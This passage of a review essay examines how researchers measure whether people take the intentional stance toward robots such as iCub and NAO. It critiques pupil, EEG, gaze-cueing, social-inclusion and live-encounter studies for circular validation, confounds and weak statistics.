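The pupil results are even less clear. The 9 mechanistically inclined people had wider pupils when their answer matched the behaviour they had just seen (p = .005), meaning a mentalistic answer after the humanlike behaviour or a mechanistic answer after the machine-like one. The 12 mentalistically inclined people tended to have wider pupils when they gave mentalistic answers, whichever behaviour they had watched, but this difference was not significant (p = .083).

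One significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two groups differ. The test of that difference was significant only when the researchers added back the 13 people without a clear bias. The larger problem for measuring the stance is that wide pupils accompanied mentalistic answers in one condition and mechanistic answers in the other, so a researcher could not tell from pupil size alone which stance someone had taken.

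The researchers suggest that the mentalistic group seemed less responsive to what iCub did because these people might have a lower need for cognition. They did not measure need for cognition, and the suggestion conflicts with the small positive correlations that Spatola and colleagues found.

People answered faster when they moved the slider close to either end than when they placed it near the middle. Response times therefore indicated how decided people were, but not whether they held a mechanistic or a mentalistic view.

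### Checking a new measure against the old one

The EEG and pupil studies both judged a physiological measure by how well it matched the InStance Test. This is circular, because researchers wanted such measures partly to overcome the weaknesses of questionnaires. If a brain rhythm closely matches InStance scores, but those scores partly reflect something other than the stance, the rhythm may be a marker of that instead. If the match is poor, either the rhythm or the questionnaire could be at fault, and the comparison can't show which.

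Random error in the questionnaire also limits how closely a marker can match its scores. If the InStance Test's alpha of 0.83 is a fair estimate of its reliability, even a perfect marker of whatever the test measures could correlate with the scores at no more than about 0.91 (√0.83). If the test measures something other than the stance, a marker of the stance itself could correlate much more weakly.

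The pupil study was more circular because the researchers sorted people into mechanistic and mentalistic groups by their overall InStance scores, then used those groups to help predict the same people's answers to the same test. Measuring each person's tendency beforehand with a separate test would have avoided this.

No established implicit measure could replace the questionnaire as a standard. Dacey and Coane (2023) point out in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* that researchers have no validated measure of implicit anthropomorphism to check new ones against.

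One way to test a marker is to change something that ought to affect the stance, then see whether the marker changes. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (2025) studied vicarious agency through people's perception of time intervals. They report that it did not occur when people perceived the robot as an object. This is better evidence than a correlation with InStance scores, because the marker and the difference in perception do not both come from the same questionnaire.

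This approach works only if the change affects the stance and little else. Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile?* reports that 60 people who heard stories about robots behaving well, badly or neutrally judged the same neutral robot face as friendlier or more hostile, depending on the story. In a second experiment, EEG recordings from 30 people showed that such stories affected an early response associated with perceiving faces and a later one associated with evaluating them. These effects might be signs that people saw intentions in the robots, but a knife can also look sinister to someone who has heard that it was used in a murder, even though they don't think it had intentions.

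### When the two kinds of measure disagree

Implicit and explicit measures often give different results for the same robot. Pekçetin and colleagues, citing the 2022 systematic review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, report that non-verbal measures tend to show stronger attributions of mental states to robots than verbal ones do. People may be understating what they think. Giebeler's *In the Face of Uncertainty* proposes that people may be reluctant to say that robots can feel because saying so seems to violate a social norm. If so, the implicit measures would reflect people's views more accurately.

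Direct questions and quick reactions may also both be accurate measures of different things. Datteri observes that few experiments on robots set out to study whether people believe that robots' minds exist. Asking people directly whether Pepper has feelings comes close to testing that belief, while their quick reactions may depend on how they interpret its behaviour in the moment. Dacey and Coane cite research in which people treated a computer as a social agent while refusing to say that it had human traits. These responses are consistent, just as people can follow a cartoon character's motives without believing that the character has a mind.

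If there are two processes, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Dacey and Coane describe an attempt with a robot called Robovie. For the explicit measure, participants rated Robovie's human traits after playing a game with it. For the implicit measure, they saw a picture of Robovie or another robot, then decided whether a silhouette showed a person or an object. The researchers expected that if people implicitly saw Robovie as human, its picture would make human silhouettes easier to recognise. They tried to shift the explicit ratings by changing how motivated people were, and the implicit responses by changing how emotional Robovie seemed.

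The picture had the expected effect, but the researchers could not shift the two measures independently. They attributed this to complicated connections between the underlying processes. The same result would be expected if there were only one process, or if the silhouette task did not measure implicit anthropomorphism. The researchers conceded that the task's validity was open to question.

Even implicit measures of the same response can differ. Dacey and Coane showed people pictures of animals that looked happy or sad, then asked them to sort words as positive or negative. People made more mistakes when the word clashed with the animal's apparent emotion, but they were not consistently slower. A study that recorded only response times could have missed the effect. Dacey and Coane conclude that researchers probably need a collection of implicit measures, because several automatic processes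 likely contribute to anthropomorphism.

The most direct comparison for robots comes from the Pepper project, in which the same 160 people completed both an implicit and an explicit task. In the explicit task, they rated statements such as "This robot can feel hunger" from 1 to 7 (Pekçetin, Acarturk and Urgen, 2024, *Investigating Mind Perception in HRI through Real-Time Implicit and Explicit Measurements*). *Dynamics of Mind Perception in Human-Robot Interaction* (Pekçetin, 2024) reports that people attributed more mind to the human than to the robot in both tasks, and that the implicit task revealed subtler effects, especially for agency and types of action.

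However, everyone did the timed task first, so people may have rated the statements in line with the choices they had just made. Varying the order would show how much of the agreement between the two measures comes from this. To find out which measure to trust when they differ, researchers could also record how the same people later behave with the robot, for example in a false-belief task, and see which measure better predicts that behavior.

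## Pictures, instructions and live robots as test settings

Researchers must also decide what participants will see or do before the measurement. They can show participants a picture of a robot with a claim about what controls it, let them interact freely with a robot, or have a robot follow a script in the same room as them. This choice affects which explanations of a result the researchers can rule out.

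### Changing what people believe about a robot

In a belief manipulation, researchers change only what they tell people about a robot. Several such manipulations use gaze cueing, in which a face on a screen looks left or right before a letter appears on one side. People usually identify the letter faster if the face looked towards it, even when they know that the gaze doesn't predict where the letter will appear. The gaze-cueing effect is the size of this advantage in milliseconds.

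Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, used photographs of a woman and a robot. When they described each face accurately, the effect was 14 milliseconds for the woman and 5 for the robot. They then told a second group that a human controlled the robot's eyes, and the effect for the robot rose to 15 milliseconds. They told a third group that the woman was a human-like mannequin, and the effect for her photograph fell to 4. The photographs never changed, so appearance can't explain these shifts.

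Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues (2014), in *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information*, recorded EEG while the same people saw one robot face in two sessions. They told participants in one session that a human controlled the robot's eyes and in the other that a program did. They examined a brain response that occurs 100 to 140 milliseconds after a letter appears and is usually larger when people are already attending to the spot where it appears. The response was larger for letters on the side the robot had looked at when participants believed that a human controlled the eyes, but not when they believed that a program did. The difference between the two conditions was significant (p = .008).

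Despite this early timing, people had time to decide to follow a human's gaze and ignore a program's, so the effect of belief on attention may not be automatic. The 100 milliseconds are counted from the letter, which appeared 600 milliseconds after the robot moved its eyes. Before the second session, participants also read that the only change was in who controlled the eyes, which made the purpose of the comparison easier to guess.

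In *Believing androids* (2017), Özdem, Wiese and colleagues repeated the comparison in a brain scanner. Activity in the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of each side of the brain, increased when the robot looked the wrong way, and increased more when people believed a human controlled the eyes. Their response times showed no such difference. Wykowska notes in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (2020) that this region is involved in both redirecting attention and reasoning about mental states, so the extra activity need not mean that people were thinking about the robot's intentions.

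The effect of belief on response times also varies a lot. For the robot's face, it was 11 milliseconds in 2012, about 4 in 2014, and not significant in 2017. The experiments differ, so this may not be a real decline, but gaze cueing would be an unreliable test of whether an individual has taken the intentional stance. Following a robot's gaze is also not enough to show that someone has taken this stance. *Can the robot "see" what I see?* points out that arrows direct people's attention automatically too.

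Some reactions don't seem to depend on belief. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng, 2016) describes an experiment in which people opened or closed a hand while watching another hand do the same or the opposite. Telling them that a robot controlled the human hand on the screen did not change how much the hand's movement interfered with their own.

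### Whose intentions people have in mind

According to the German instructions in the 2014 study, a person's eye movements were "directly transferred in real-time to the robot face through a computer". A participant who believed this had good reason to attribute intentions to that person but did not need to attribute any to the robot, just as an audience can follow a puppet show without attributing intentions to the puppets. Wiese and colleagues concede that their participants may have treated the robot as a representation of an intentional agent.

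The experiments show what happens when people think a human mind is behind a robot's movements. That is largely enough for a psychologist who wants to know whether beliefs affect attention. But an engineer's robot will have no hidden operator, so the engineer needs to know what happens when people explain the robot's movements by its own beliefs and desires.

Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, separated the two, though with computers instead of robots. Twenty-four students played rock, paper, scissors in a brain scanner against four supposed opponents. Two were human, one playing to win and the other following a script. The other two were computer programs, one analysing the student's strategy and the other following a script. In fact, a computer chose every move at random.

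Brain regions associated with reasoning about mental states were more active when students thought their opponent was playing to win, whether the opponent was a human or a computer. Parts of the same network were also more active for human opponents than for computers. An experiment that compares only a thinking human with a mindless machine could not separate these two effects.

Researchers could do the same with a robot by telling everyone that no human is involved, then describing the robot either as pursuing a goal or as following a fixed script. They would still need to check that people weren't just trying harder against the cleverer opponent.

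In *Social inclusion of robots depends on the way a robot is presented*, Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022) also avoided mentioning a human operator. Participants played an online ball-tossing game, supposedly with another person and iCub, though a program controlled both. The other "person" soon stopped throwing to iCub, and the researchers counted how often participants threw to it. Between two rounds, participants watched a 40-second video in which iCub either performed a goal-directed action or was installed and calibrated.

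The researchers expected the goal-directed video to make people include iCub more, but the installation video had the larger effect. The share of throws to iCub rose from 52.2 to 58.0 per cent after the installation video (p < .001) and from 51.8 to 55.7 per cent after the goal-directed one (p = .06). The researchers suggest that people were more comfortable with a robot that matched their expectations.

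These p-values overstate how certain the result is. After the videos, the two groups differed by 2.3 percentage points, while individuals within each group typically varied by about 17. With 147 people, each counted once, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, which is larger than the difference. The published analysis reports much less uncertainty, close to what treating every throw as independent would give. There is no sign that the goal-directed video made people include iCub more than the installation video did, but the evidence that it made them include the robot less is weak.

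The study also did not measure whether either video changed how people explained iCub's behaviour. Datteri criticised the gaze experiments for the same omission. A player might throw the ball to iCub out of fairness or to keep a three-way game going. Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Social Inclusion of Humanoid Robots*, adapted the game to a physical robot and found that people included it equally often before and after learning about its mechanics and software. Inclusion may therefore be a poor measure of the intentional stance.

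### Letting people interact freely

*Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* argues that open-ended encounters can't show which of a robot's behaviours mattered. The mobile rubbish bins that Yamaji and colleagues built illustrate the problem. Children might have put litter in because the bins bowed, because the bins approached them, or because a moving bin was new to them. In a free encounter, the robot's behaviour may also depend on what the person does, so two children can be reacting to quite different behaviour.

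Researchers could solve part of this problem without moving to a laboratory by placing the bins in the same public space every day and deciding at random whether the bins bow or only approach. A difference in litter collected would show the effect of bowing in ordinary surroundings, but researchers would still need to measure the intentional stance separately.

### From an online survey to a live robot

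Results from pictures and videos may not hold when people meet the robot in person. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues ran two online experiments, then combined them in a live one with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They used a five-point scale to measure mind perception, not the intentional stance.

In the first online experiment, people saw a picture of NAO with a description that suggested either more or less of a mind. Ratings averaged 2.79 with the description suggesting more of a mind and 2.14 with the other. In the second, people watched videos of NAO playing a puzzle game. A sociable version said "we", gestured, looked at the player and said that it enjoyed the game, while an unsociable version did little beyond what the game required. Ratings averaged 2.39 for the sociable version and 1.79 for the unsociable one. Both experiments' differences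 were statistically significant.

In the live experiment, 99 people at Uppsala University read one of the descriptions and then played the game with one version of the robot. The description made a difference of 0.19 points, down from 0.65 online. The robot's behaviour also made a difference of 0.19, down from 0.60. Neither live effect was significant.

The paper's title says that framing and behaviour influence mind perception "in Virtual but not Real-World Environments", but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than the title suggests. When the researchers tested whether the effects were smaller live than online, neither difference was significant (p = .069 for the description and .107 for behaviour). A sample of 99 would also usually be too small to detect effects of the size observed in the live experiment. The live effects were probably smaller than the online ones, but the results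 don't establish whether they were zero.

A drop could also have causes other than physical presence. The online participants were paid survey workers who watched for a few minutes, while the live participants were mostly students who played the game themselves in a session of about 25 minutes. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a live encounter offers many other cues to a robot's mind, so each cue has less effect. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation only after seeing the results.

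The description may have had less effect in the live experiment partly because participants played a whole game between reading it and answering the questionnaire. In the online experiment, the description and the questionnaire were on the same page, so participants could rate NAO's mind by repeating what they had just read. If so, the online experiment exaggerated the effect of the description, and a live robot would not be needed to reduce it. Putting a delay or an unrelated task between the description and the online questionnaire would test this.

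### Scripted encounters with iCub

Wykowska's laboratory has tried to combine the advantages of these settings by having a physical robot follow a script. Wykowska and colleagues argued in 2016 that humanoid robots offer "a perfect compromise between ecological validity and experimental control". A robot can repeat a movement far more exactly than an actor can, and researchers can change one part of the movement while keeping the rest the same.

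In 2024, Marchesi and colleagues compared the main options:

| Setting | Experimental control | Replicability | Likely to generalise to real life | Ease of use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures on a screen | Very high | Very high | Low | High | Low |
| Virtual reality | Very high | High | Medium | Low | Medium to high |
| Humanoid robot | Very high | High | High | Low | Medium to high |
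| Human partner | Medium to low | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Robots rate higher than virtual reality only on how well results should generalise, because people and robots share a physical space and can handle the same objects. Marchesi and colleagues acknowledge that virtual characters can look and act more like humans and are easier to redesign.

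The rating of "very high" for control over robots seems generous, because robots have technical problems that pictures on a screen do not. When the laboratory repeated two of its experiments in Singapore, the researchers had to exclude 9 of 44 people from one because faults, such as the robot's head starting to move at the wrong time, left too few usable trials. In the other, they excluded 20 of the 72 people who met a humanlike iCub, because the robot's joints failed or it could not recognise faces behind masks.

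The first of these experiments was a live version of gaze cueing. iCub sat between two screens and either made eye contact with the participant or looked down at the table. It then turned towards one of the screens, and a letter appeared on either that screen or the other. In Italy, the gaze-cueing effect was about 14 milliseconds after eye contact and 5 without it. In Singapore, the figures were about 17 and 11. Eye contact strengthened the effect in the combined data (p = .002), and the researchers found no significant difference between the countries.

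Scripting the robot let the researchers isolate the effect of eye contact, because iCub's head turned by the same amount whether or not it had made eye contact first. They also report that eye contact did not have this effect in experiments that showed the robot's face on a screen, which suggests that physical presence matters here. But the experiment measured attention, not how people explained what iCub did.

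### Watching films with iCub

The other experiment measured the intentional stance directly. People completed half of the InStance Test, sat about 1.3 metres from iCub to watch three short documentary clips with it, and then completed the other half. With some participants, iCub behaved like a human companion. It greeted them, asked their name, made eye contact, showed sadness, awe or happiness in response to the clips, and said goodbye. A hidden experimenter triggered its greetings. With others, it behaved like a machine, describing its calibration, repeating the same movements and beeping at the clips.

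The table gives average InStance scores, which are higher when answers are more mentalistic.

| Country | iCub's behaviour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Humanlike | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
| Italy | Machine-like | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore | Humanlike | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

Scores might rise a little because people have spent time with a robot, so the useful figure is the change after humanlike behaviour minus the change after machine-like behaviour. This difference was 10.8 points in Italy (12.36 − 1.56) and 6.7 in Singapore (5.85 − (−0.88)).

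Marchesi and colleagues conclude that the effect is robust enough to generalise across laboratories and continents. The effect went in the same direction in both countries, which is encouraging. However, their main test combined the new Singaporean data with the original Italian data, and they do not report a separate test for Singapore, so a strong Italian effect could have produced much of the significant result.

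The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough significance test, but only with a guess at the correlation between people's scores before and after the films. If that correlation was 0.5, the standard error of Singapore's 6.7-point difference would be about 3.7, giving a t of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A higher correlation could make the difference significant. The effects in the two countries didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't show they were equal, since Singapore's was about three-fifths the size of Italy's.

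The experiment has an advantage over a survey because people changed their answers after meeting a robot. It also measured the stance before and after an encounter, as Schellen and Wykowska had asked for in 2019. But their complaint about open-ended encounters applies to it too. The humanlike iCub differed from the machine-like one in its greeting, eye contact, emotional reactions, movements and voice (an actor's recording instead of synthetic speech), and any of these could have raised the scores.

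In the laboratory's earlier pupil study, only iCub's head and eye movements varied, and average InStance scores did not differ. This hints that people may need a robot to speak to them or show emotion before they change how they explain its behaviour. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, but researchers could test this by repeating the film session with one element removed at a time, such as the greeting or the eye contact.

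The study also still used photographs to measure the outcome. After watching films with iCub, people judged why it was grasping or pointing in unrelated pictures. Their answers show whether the encounter changed their general view of iCub, but not whether they had explained its laughter during a film by what it thought or felt. Asking about the reactions they had just seen would address this more directly, but the answers would be harder to compare because people who met the machine-like iCub saw different reactions.

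It is also unclear how long the change lasts. The clips took about four minutes in total, and people completed the second half of the test soon afterwards. Researchers studying repeated meetings have mostly examined other outcomes. Marchesi and colleagues cite work by Laban and colleagues in which caregivers talked to a social robot for longer and in more detail after five weeks. Wykowska and colleagues describe children with autism who became better at following another's attention after several weeks of games with a pet-like robot. People might open up to a robot because they have grown used to it, whatever they think explains its behaviour. Giving the InStance Test at the first and last meetings, and again some weeks later, would show whether they had also come to explain that behaviour differently.
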